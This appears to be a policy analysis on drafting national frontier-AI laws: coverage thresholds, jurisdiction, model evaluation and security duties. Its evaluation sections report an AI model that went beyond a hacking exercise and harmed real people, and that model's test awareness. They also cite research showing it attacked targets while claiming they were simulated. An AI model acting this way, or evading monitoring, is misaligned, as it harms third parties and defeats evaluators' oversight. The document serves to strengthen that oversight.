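Almost every law starts from training compute because developers plan it in advance, whereas a model's abilities become clear only in testing. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. Engineers estimate a run's compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, might then add 15%, bringing the total to about 1.04 × 10^26. This puts the model over the threshold if the law counts later training.

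Outsiders usually don't have these numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates them, and CSIS reported Epoch's count for May 2026 as three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three, most likely because Epoch lacked data on it rather than because it was small.

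South Korean officials, however, believed in January 2026 that no model in the world met their law's criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The Asia Business Daily reported that no model had reached the computing threshold of 10^26, although all three models on Epoch's list were already on sale. A regulator that cannot require developers to disclose how much computing they used may not know whether its law applies to anyone.

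Compute thresholds also go out of date in two ways. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers companies well behind the frontier, and as methods improve, it can miss models that reach the same abilities with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 6.25 × 10^24 after four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones.

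Training cost is harder to establish than compute. A company that owns its data centres can choose the price it charges itself and can leave failed experiments out of the total. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS noted that the training leading up to it seems to have cost far more. A Michigan bill tries to deal with this by setting a low threshold of $5 million for a single model, but covering only developers whose models cost over $100 million in the previous twelve months.

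How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. New York's original bill covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses the same figures but requires a model to meet only one of them, so it would also cover an expensive model trained with less computing.

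A company's revenue indicates how much paperwork it can afford, but not what its model can do. A laboratory funded by investors may have almost no revenue, and a test based on last year's accounts misses a company that grew quickly this year. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, therefore counts spending too. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Because the bill requires both, a laboratory that spends $10 billion but has no revenue would still fall outside that tier.

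Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it works badly as the entry test. A developer would have to evaluate its model to learn whether the law required an evaluation, and could escape the law by testing carelessly. Capability works better as a ground for designation, because officials can then act on evidence from anyone, such as a safety institute or an outside researcher. But designation is slow, because officials have to notice the model first, often after its release, and the developer may challenge their decision in court.

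### The tests in each law

| Law | Models covered | Stricter tier | Can officials add a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations | None within this category | Yes, by designation |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Developer and affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | No |
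| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, state of the art, and able to cause widespread and significant effects | None | No, but a new decree could lower the compute figure |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers based on revenue and AI spending | No; officials could only raise the figures |

A developer above the EU's line can ask the AI Office for a waiver, as Kodama and Chen noted. For the American states, the statutes are a safer guide than the summaries. California's SB 53, which the AI law database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report on release, must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. CSIS described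 the law as covering only models whose developers have revenue of at least $500 million, but the revenue test determines only who must also write and follow a safety framework.

The New York State Assembly's (2026) bill amending the RAISE Act uses the same two tiers, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold, so older accounts of New York's law describe tests that no longer apply. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and many of its duties start only in 2028.

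Some summaries also get the unit wrong. CSIS and Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* both give the thresholds in operations "per second". The American statutes count the total number of operations, so a drafter who copied "per second" would be regulating a computer's speed instead.

A model must meet all three of South Korea's tests to be covered, as Eichen explained. A developer could therefore contest coverage by disputing the broadest test, which is whether the model could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Under the EU's approach, a similar judgement would let officials extend coverage to a smaller model.

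### Four invented developers

Suppose four companies offer models in all of these places. Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and has revenue of $20 billion. Birch used 5 × 10^25 and has $800 million. Cedar used 2 × 10^26, has $100 million, and publishes its model's weights. Dogwood used only 8 × 10^24, but it trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one (called distillation), and the model is very good at breaking into computer systems.

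| Developer | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Covered | Covered, stricter tier | Covered if it also meets the other two tests |
| Birch | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cedar | Covered | Covered, lower tier | Covered if it also meets the other two tests |
| Dogwood | Only if the AI Office designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

Birch's revenue is well over $500 million, but the American state laws don't cover Birch because its model used half the required compute. Cedar used four times as much compute as Birch, yet California requires little more from it than a short report and notice of incidents. If Cedar fails to provide them, the state cannot impose a civil penalty, because the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers. The New York and Illinois clauses have the same limit. Under the FRONTIER Act,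 Cedar would count as "large" only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development.

Dogwood may be the most dangerous of the four, but no law covers it automatically. A law could add the stronger model's compute to Dogwood's total, but that would also cover students who train a small model on a chatbot's answers. New York once considered a separate tier for distilled models but dropped it. CSIS pointed out that such a rule misses small models that became powerful through other techniques.

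California has not solved the problem either. Legislators dropped a provision on smaller developers from SB 53, but it would only have required the attorney general to propose a new law. The enacted law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must favour tests of coverage that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria are sensible, but Dogwood would remain outside the law until the legislature changed the definitions.

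### A coverage clause

A country starting afresh can combine a numerical threshold with designation:

> (1) A model is covered if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, counting the original training and all later training. (2) The regulator may designate any other general-purpose model if it has evidence that the model can give serious help with an attack described in this Act, or can evade human control, to a degree comparable with covered models. (3) A designation takes effect when the developer receives it. The regulator must publish its reasons within 30 days, and an appeal does not suspend the designation. (4) A developer that expects to exceed the figure in subsection (1) must notify the regulator before training begins and supply its calculation. The regulator may require any developer to supply the same calculation for a model already trained. (5) The regulator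 may raise or lower the figure in subsection (1) after public consultation.

This clause covers Alder, Birch and Cedar at once and lets the regulator reach Dogwood. The lower threshold adds less work than it seems to, since a company with a model above 10^25 that sells in Europe already prepares the EU's documents. It also covers some older models that are no longer near the frontier, which the regulator should be able to exempt. Subsection (4) deals with undisclosed compute, at least for companies that answer truthfully. Officials can check an answer against how many chips the company used and for how long.

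Revenue can then determine something narrower, such as how often a developer needs an outside audit. Cedar might reasonably have one every two years instead of annually, but it should have the same duty as Alder to report a serious incident.

The clause also needs a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under South Korea's guidelines, according to Eichen, a company may take over the developer's duties if it retrains at least a third of the parameters or fine-tunes the model in a way that changes its risks. California counts only the developer's own compute, so a company that uses a small amount of training to strip the safeguards from another firm's model does not become a frontier developer. The Korean rule handles this case better, but it also covers deployment changes that expand a model's use, so a hospital that connects a model to its records could be treated as a developer.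 A national law should limit the rule to changes that weaken safeguards or add dangerous capabilities.

### Offering a model as the legal hook

A parliament can sensibly impose duties on a foreign company only if the company has some connection to the country. The simplest connection is that the company offers a model to people there. The law needs to define "offer", which could include opening accounts for residents, taking their payments, or selling access to a local business that builds its own product on the model. A developer that makes a reasonable effort to maintain a geographical block should not be covered because a resident gets around it.

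South Korea uses a broader test. Its law applies to foreign AI systems that affect users or markets in the country, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state.

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health portal was a prototype, so a law covering only models on offer in Australia would not have covered it. But a law that applies whenever a system affects the country could cover a company that had never dealt with anyone there and had no reason to know its laws. It is better to cover every developer that offers models in the country, and to apply the duties to all of that developer's frontier models. OpenAI sells to Australians, so its unreleased prototypes would be covered too.

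### A representative in the country

Officials also need a local contact for developers based abroad. The EU requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the Union. South Korea has a similar rule for foreign AI businesses that have no local address and meet any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, puts the two revenue figures at $662 million and $6.6 million.

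A company that meets any one of the three thresholds must appoint a representative. One threshold is $7 million in AI sales, and almost any commercial frontier developer sells more than that, so the rule covers more than the largest technology companies, contrary to what IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* claims. A developer that gives its model away could still fall below all three thresholds, so a national law should require a representative from every covered developer, without a revenue threshold.

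The representative must also have authority, because a law firm that only forwards letters is of little use in an emergency. The statute should authorize the representative to accept legal documents. It should also require the representative to keep current copies of the developer's safety documents and be able to reach a responsible engineer at any hour. These provisions improve communication but don't guarantee that the country can collect a fine from a company whose money is abroad.

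New York and Illinois require large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and three contacts. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains that state's version of the rule. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so rivals and researchers can point out who is missing. This helps a regulator that lacks reliable compute figures. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme, which would suit a small country with no budget for a new regulator.

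### Cloud hosts, resellers and government contracts

If a foreign developer ignores the law, the regulator may have more success acting through local companies that distribute its model. SB 1047 would have required computing providers to check the identity of customers who trained large models. The EU's legislators never seriously considered such duties, according to CSIS, and later American bills left them out.

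A country that only uses foreign models can ask for much less. It could require cloud hosts and resellers to check that a covered model's developer is on the national register before supplying the model to the public, and to stop supplying a model within a set time if the regulator orders it. They would not have to judge whether the model was safe. However, they would bear the consequences of another company's breach, so the regulator should issue the order only after the developer has had a chance to respond. This method also has little effect on developers that sell directly to users from their own websites.

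Governments can also set conditions when they buy frontier models. A health ministry, for example, can require registration and prompt incident reports in any contract, even before parliament has passed a law. If the developer breaks the contract, the ministry can end it and sue under local law. These conditions belong in the first contract, because a ministry that already depends on one model may be reluctant to cancel. They will not affect developers that sell nothing to the state.

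### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer must still assess the risks of a model it later releases, but a model it never intends to release may fall outside the law.

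California's law applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with revenue over $500 million must cover the risks of internal use in its framework, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

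A distant country has a weaker claim to regulate a model that runs only on a company's own servers in Texas. Even New York's act wouldn't cover that model if nobody developed, deployed or operated it in New York. But the model could still harm people in the distant country if someone stole its weights, or if it escaped control and attacked computers there. A reasonable compromise is to require any developer that offers models in the country to supply the internal-use summaries it already writes for California, and to report any incident in which an unreleased model affects the country's people or systems. Requiring advance approval for internal experiments abroad would be much harder to justify and probably impossible to enforce.

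### Models with public weights

Publishing its weights does not exempt Cedar from any of the laws in the table. California's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which matters for a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights.

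A regulator can order Alder to switch off a model, but ordering Cedar to withdraw its weights achieves very little once thousands of people have copied them. For open models, the important duties must therefore apply before publication, and the evaluation should assume that users will remove the safeguards. The law should also treat uploading a model that residents can download as offering it in the country. Otherwise, Cedar could argue that it serves nobody there.

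A company in the country may also host Cedar's model for paying customers. If Cedar has no money or staff there, this host may be the only company the regulator can reach. The law can reasonably require the host to monitor its own service and report incidents, but the host cannot repeat tests that Cedar should have done before release. Researchers who only study the weights should have none of these duties. New York exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. A national exemption should likewise depend on the activity, so that a university cannot use it for a commercial service.

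### How much a small market can demand

A developer's threat to leave a small market, or delay new models there, is most believable when that country alone demands something expensive, such as months of local testing. If the country mainly asks for existing documents, a developer that left would save a few days of staff time and lose its customers there to a competitor. Before accepting that a company might leave, legislators should therefore ask which duty it objects to and what that duty would cost beyond the work it already does.

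The developer's home government can also cut off access. CSIS reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive barring anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS's study ends that month, so drafters should check whether the directive still applies. The order covered foreigners regardless of their countries' laws, which weakens the argument that light regulation guarantees access. Smaller countries also have reason to be cautious, because the US could threaten a similar order in a dispute about their laws.

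The United States might also respond with tariffs. Its administration has tried to stop American states from regulating these companies and has little reason to be gentler with foreign governments. A country can reduce the risk by applying the same tests to domestic and foreign developers and by keeping its duties close to those already in force in the United States. A duty is hard to call discriminatory when California imposes it on the same company. But a good legal argument may not deter a government that wants to retaliate, and a country that sells much of its output to the United States risks losing export sales as well as access to chatbots.

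Several countries would be in a stronger position if they acted together. The American states show how this can work without a treaty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as California and New York. A company can therefore prepare largely the same documents for all three states, and would have to leave three large markets to avoid the requirements. Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea have about 330 million people between them, nearly three-quarters of the EU's population. If they used the same threshold, accepted the same filing and started enforcement on the same day, a developer could no longer punish one of them at little loss to itself.

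Joint action is slow, and the duties tend to be only as strict as the most reluctant member will accept. A developer or its home government may also offer one country early access to a new model in return for an exemption. Each country should therefore pass its own law first, with definitions that the others can copy. The law should require the minister to publish the reasons for any exemption before it takes effect. The countries could also agree that when one of them designates a model such as Dogwood's, the others will review the same evidence within 30 days.

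## Writing the duty to evaluate models

A developer can't choose safeguards against an ability it has never looked for, so the duty to evaluate comes before the duties to secure and monitor. In a 2025 index quoted by CSIS, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. The earlier sample statute sets a trigger, a deadline and a record for the duty. A drafter still has to decide how hard the testers must try, who may do the testing, and what the developer must do after a bad result.

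### Which risks to test for

The four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice make a good statutory minimum, since the companies that signed the Code already test for them. California's list is similar, but according to Kodama and Chen, it leaves out mass manipulation and includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own.

The American laws also cover only very large harms, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Testers can't use such thresholds, because they can measure whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen but not how many people would die if someone followed them. The evaluation duty should therefore refer to a model's abilities and leave thresholds for harm to other parts of the law.

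The duty to evaluate should also cover propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A test of ability alone would have shown that Mythos 5 was good at hacking, but not the more worrying fact that it sometimes went beyond the exercise.

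AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. A statute should also require containment, because a badly isolated test can cause the harm it is meant to detect.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. This requirement is worth including in any national law, because without it a developer that finds nothing in the tests the law lists has no reason to keep looking.

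### When the developer must test

The Code requires only quick interim tests during development. A developer might run them when training passes a certain amount of computing or when more staff get access to the model. The developer can leave the full assessment until shortly before release.

The prototype that entered the Australian health portal shows why release is too late for the first test. It would be better to require testing before a developer first lets a model act on systems outside a sealed test environment. A distant country can't realistically approve that step, but it can require any developer that offers models there to test beforehand and to include the dated results in the report it files on release. An official can then check whether the developer tested the model before that step.

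The law also needs to define "release". In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to the first Mythos model, and a developer could argue that such a preview is not a release. The law can prevent this argument by requiring the full evaluation before anyone outside the company other than evaluators gets access.

Changes to a released model are harder to regulate because developers make them constantly. According to the summary of the act in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois requires a transparency report before a large developer deploys a "substantially modified" model. The Code goes further and requires a new assessment before some changes, but it lets developers skip some work on a "similarly safe or safer" model. A model qualifies if it scores no higher than an earlier reference model on quick benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

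Exempting a smaller, weaker version of an existing model from full evaluation is sensible, since the tests would add little. The weakness is that the reference model may never have had a full assessment itself. The Code allows this if the model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A national law should accept only reference models that have passed the full evaluation.

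### How hard the testers must try

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers have tried to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. They can use a version with few or no safeguards, give the model tools and more computing time, reword the prompts, and train it briefly on the type of task. They should also check for software bugs, because a bug that cuts off the model's replies can produce a low score.

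A statute can't list the right testing techniques, because they change every few months. The Code does better by requiring testers to at least match the efforts of the people who would plausibly misuse the model, and to test it in a setting that matches how customers will use it. If customers will run the model as an agent with a web browser and a code editor, a question-and-answer test is not enough. An inspector can compare the tests with these standards, but the standards are weak for open models, which outsiders can retrain for years after the test.

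If a model completes a dangerous task once in a hundred tries on average, a tester who tries it five times will probably conclude that the model can't do it. Someone who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The law should therefore require developers to report how many attempts they allowed, how much computing each attempt used, and how the score changed as they used more. The trend matters because a score that was still rising when the testing budget ran out does not show the model's limit.

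### What testers need and what they must record

A person with an ordinary account can discover that a model is dangerous but can't establish that it is safe. The Code lists what fuller access may include:

- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its raw output probabilities;
- its activations, the internal signals it produces while working;
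- the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough computing, staff and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

Each of these also gives a thief another way in. To reduce that risk, evaluators can do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies.

The Model Report under the European Commission's chapter must give all the relevant results, the scoring method and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. Requiring all the relevant results matters because a developer could run five versions of a test and accurately report only the mildest result. A national law can make this kind of selection harder by requiring the developer to send the regulator a dated test plan before testing begins and later explain every departure from it. The developer should also keep the code and test data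 so that someone else can repeat the work.

### What result obliges the developer to act

A test is only a formality if its result cannot change the developer's decision. Under the Code, and under laws that bind developers to their own frameworks, the developer sets its own limit.

The statute can at least fix the limit in time and decide who bears the doubt:

> (1) Before testing begins, the developer must state in its test plan, for each dangerous ability, the result at which it will treat the model as having that ability. (2) If a test reaches that result, or is too weak to rule it out, the developer must not make the model available until it has added safeguards and tested them against people trying to defeat them. (3) If an independent evaluator disagrees with the developer's conclusion, the developer must send both accounts to the regulator at least ten business days before release.

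The words "too weak to rule it out" will attract the most lobbying. They mean that poor tests delay the launch. Without them, a developer would benefit from poor tests, because a test that found nothing would count as a pass however little it could have found. The ten days in subsection (3) prevent a company from hiding a disagreement until customers already depend on the model. They don't give the regulator a veto, which would need a separate power.

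### Independent evaluation in existing laws

The laws differ most on whether anyone outside the company has to look.

| Place | Outside check | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | The model |
| California and New York | None; developers disclose whether they used third parties | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Illinois | Annual audit, from January 2028 | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
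| Australia (planned) | Developers must permit it | The model |

Under the Code, developers need not use an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits. CSIS counts this as mandatory third-party evaluation, which is misleading because the act requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents and must judge whether the developer "substantially complied", according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. An auditor could do this without testing the model, unless the framework promised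 outside tests and the auditor wanted to check them.

Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining model risks and mitigations. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also says they are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Cooley (2026) sees the act as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended, and compares the audits with those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The shift is real, and an annual audit would catch a company that promised tests and never ran them, but it would miss one that ran poor tests honestly. The audit may also come months after the model's release.

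Australia plans to make companies "permit" independent assessment of their AI models, in So's account, or "allow" it, in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Under either wording, a developer could comply even if nobody had the money or skill to carry out the assessment. The bill will have to settle who picks the evaluator, who pays, and whether the model may go on sale before the assessment is finished. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that Prime Minister Albanese had earlier expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, so the drafters may not have long.

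### Why California and New York dropped the requirement

CSIS attributes New York's decision to drop outside evaluation to fierce opposition, and thinks California's decision to do the same reflects a lack of clear agreement on how to approach the question. An expert report commissioned by California's governor proposed third-party evaluations in June 2025. Legislators added the requirement only a month later, then removed it.

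The best-documented industry objection comes from Europe, where companies complained that the Code's requirement went beyond the AI Act. They had a point, because Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it. A parliament writing a new law can specify this, so the objection wouldn't apply. Companies also prefer to make such decisions themselves, based on their own products and organisation. Legislators should take the practical concerns seriously. Outside tests take time, each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, and there are few qualified evaluators.

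Yoshua Bengio, who chaired a working group on the Code, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The developer designs the test, scores the results, and earns money if the model passes. Even honest staff may stop looking once they have a result that allows the launch.

The shortage of evaluators is the strongest objection. Ziosi likewise concluded that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. But few people will start a testing firm if developers don't have to hire one, so waiting for a mature market before requiring evaluation probably means waiting indefinitely. Illinois left about eighteen months between signature and the first audits, and a national law could do the same for model tests. The Code currently lets developers that can't find a suitable evaluator release to everyone. After the initial period, the law could keep that exception but limit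 release to a small group of known customers until an evaluator has tested the model.

### Qualifying evaluators, paying them and keeping secrets

The Code lists examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant doctorate, three years of work in the field, or having designed a test that others use. It requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the particular risk as well as skill in testing models. The regulator should accredit evaluators separately for each risk, since a firm that is excellent at cyber tests may know nothing about virology. A small country can accept evaluators accredited by another regulator and focus its own effort on local risks.

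It is harder to stop payment from compromising the evaluator's independence. In Illinois the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But an auditor with perhaps five possible clients still wants each of them to hire it again next year. The cleanest remedy is for developers to pay a fixed charge into a fund from which the regulator hires the evaluator. A government that won't go that far can let the developer choose from an accredited list, but require that the evaluator change every few years and that the share of its income from each developer be published.

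The evaluator's report should reach the regulator and the developer at the same time. The Code already allows evaluators to send some of their information directly to the AI Office, and a national law could require them to send the whole report this way. If the developer sees a draft first, it can dispute the findings for weeks, and the regulator would see only the resulting version.

Developers want to keep their designs and weights secret, and the Code requires evaluators to have proper information security and to agree to protect commercially confidential information. Illinois lets the developer impose its own security and confidentiality protocols on the auditor. A national law can allow this too, but it should specify that these protocols may govern only how evaluators handle material, not which material they see or what they tell the regulator.

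Evaluators also need protection from developers, because a developer that collects the test questions can train its next model on the answers. The Code bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. For evaluators who test models after release, it also prohibits retaliation and normally limits delays in publishing their findings to 30 business days. All these rules would be just as useful for testing before release. Some results, such as a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, should go to the regulator and never to the public.

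### Government testing agreements

Several governments test models without the legal power to require testing. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses their models' abilities and national security implications before release. Under the June 2026 order, companies can likewise choose to give the government early access. The order is weaker than the process White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described that spring, in which companies would release models only after they had been "proven safe".

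The agreements appeal to companies because a government that has seen a model early is less likely to be surprised by it. But a company can leave, or allow less time for testing, without breaking any law. The results also belong to an American agency testing for American interests, and Brazil has no right to see them.

Australia's experience suggests that a country without such agreements can get some access. The Australian Government reports in its published list of AI priorities that its AI Safety Institute has begun safety testing of frontier systems. The minister Andrew Charlton described the institute as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". The institute's *AI safety science* also mentions joint testing exercises with other countries, which are probably the easiest way for a government with only a few specialists to get access.

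None of these accounts shows that Australia regularly gets access to models before their public release, and poorer countries should expect less. Any government can sign up to test a released model, or download it if it is open. For an unreleased model, a government can require an independent evaluator's full report before the model is offered in the country. This takes little extra work if the developer has already commissioned a report for Europe. Asking for the report is more realistic than asking for the model, and more useful to a regulator with three technical staff. The regulator can reserve its own legal power to test a model for cases where the report looks wrong.

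### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the model fails in none of them. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be much lower, but this test can't show it. At a 1% failure rate, a million requests would produce about 10,000 failures, and popular models handle far more than a million requests.

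Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses. That may be feasible for a short automated test, but it is impossible for a study in which human volunteers work with the model for days.

Small tests can also miss common failures. AISI saw Mythos 5 go out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If that was the true rate, a test of only ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of missing the behaviour entirely.

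The 1% bound is optimistic. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not 300 independent trials, and attackers search for requests that work instead of sending typical ones. If the software that marks the answers misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

For any test that counts failures, a statute should require the developer to compare the upper bound, rather than the observed failure rate, with its limit. Ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26%, so a developer with a limit of 1% would fail with ten such trials but pass with 300. This rewards developers for testing more. The Code mentions sample size and statistical significance only as examples of how a developer may demonstrate sound testing, which is too weak for a statute.

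### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it will in use, which has become doubtful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

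The figure is easy to overinterpret, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change its behaviour. It might have the same thought in much of its ordinary work, in which case the tests would be more representative than they look. Finding out would require measuring how often the thought occurs in real use.

This weakens the clean result above. If the model raised the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of 300 trials, only 12 trials would remain in which it didn't. Zero failures in 12 trials gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, not 1%. Even those 12 are uncertain, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. A law that lets a developer release a model on the strength of its alignment scores is relying mostly on how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

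In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A statute that follows this recommendation would bar developers from discarding a failed run on the ground that the model thought it was only a test.

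Test scores can still justify stopping a release, but they need support from other evidence to justify permitting one. Developers should report how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, with separate results for the runs in which it did and didn't. This takes almost no extra work. They should also supply records from their own internal use, where the model does real work and is less likely to treat a task as a test. If the model breaks rules there that it follows in tests, the test results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Evaluators with access to activations can look for signs of test awareness that don't appear in the written reasoning. These checks matter because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of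 them faster than the researchers had expected.

A law can also require evidence of protections that don't depend on the model behaving well. A developer might show that its agent can't reach the open internet, that a person approves every payment, or that it has identified its first thousand customers and they have agreed to close monitoring. An inspector can test each of these without assessing the model's internal state. If the case for release rests mainly on alignment scores, the regulator should be able to require such limits at first and lift them as records of real use accumulate.

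## Writing the duty to secure models

Drafters should write separate duties for security and containment. The security duty protects a model's weights from theft and sabotage. The containment duty keeps a model in training or under test out of systems it has no permission to enter. Laws tend to call both problems "cybersecurity", but they need different controls and leave different evidence. For example, cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders from the model, but it does not stop an employee from copying the weights or an intruder from altering them so that the model behaves badly for certain users.

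### The Code's security goal

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer specifies what is adequate by setting a security goal that names the attackers its defences must withstand. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers not working for a state, and "other expected threat actors". A foreign intelligence service is surely an expected attacker for the strongest models, but a developer could argue otherwise.

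The developer then adopts controls that meet the goal. The Code lists many, including a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and a review of who has access at least every six months. A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same purpose if it justifies the change in its Model Report. Outside security reviews are less certain because the Code calls for them only where the developer judges its own expertise inadequate.

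The only containment measure in this list is the use of sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out. If a model breaks into someone else's server without copying out its weights, the Code covers this only through the general duty to assess and limit the risk of losing control.

Treating the two aims as one also produces a bad exemption. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better one for free. But the exemption also covers the sandboxes, and a model can damage other people's computers even if a better one is available. A national law should limit the exemption to protections against theft.

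### What the American states require

California requires a large developer to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). The clause sensibly covers alteration as well as theft, but it sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply by describing weak security and then providing it. It also leaves out developers with less revenue, whose models may be just as attractive to thieves.

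New York's law is similar but requires more detailed frameworks. In Illinois, the annual audits of framework compliance should also cover whatever the developer promised about security.

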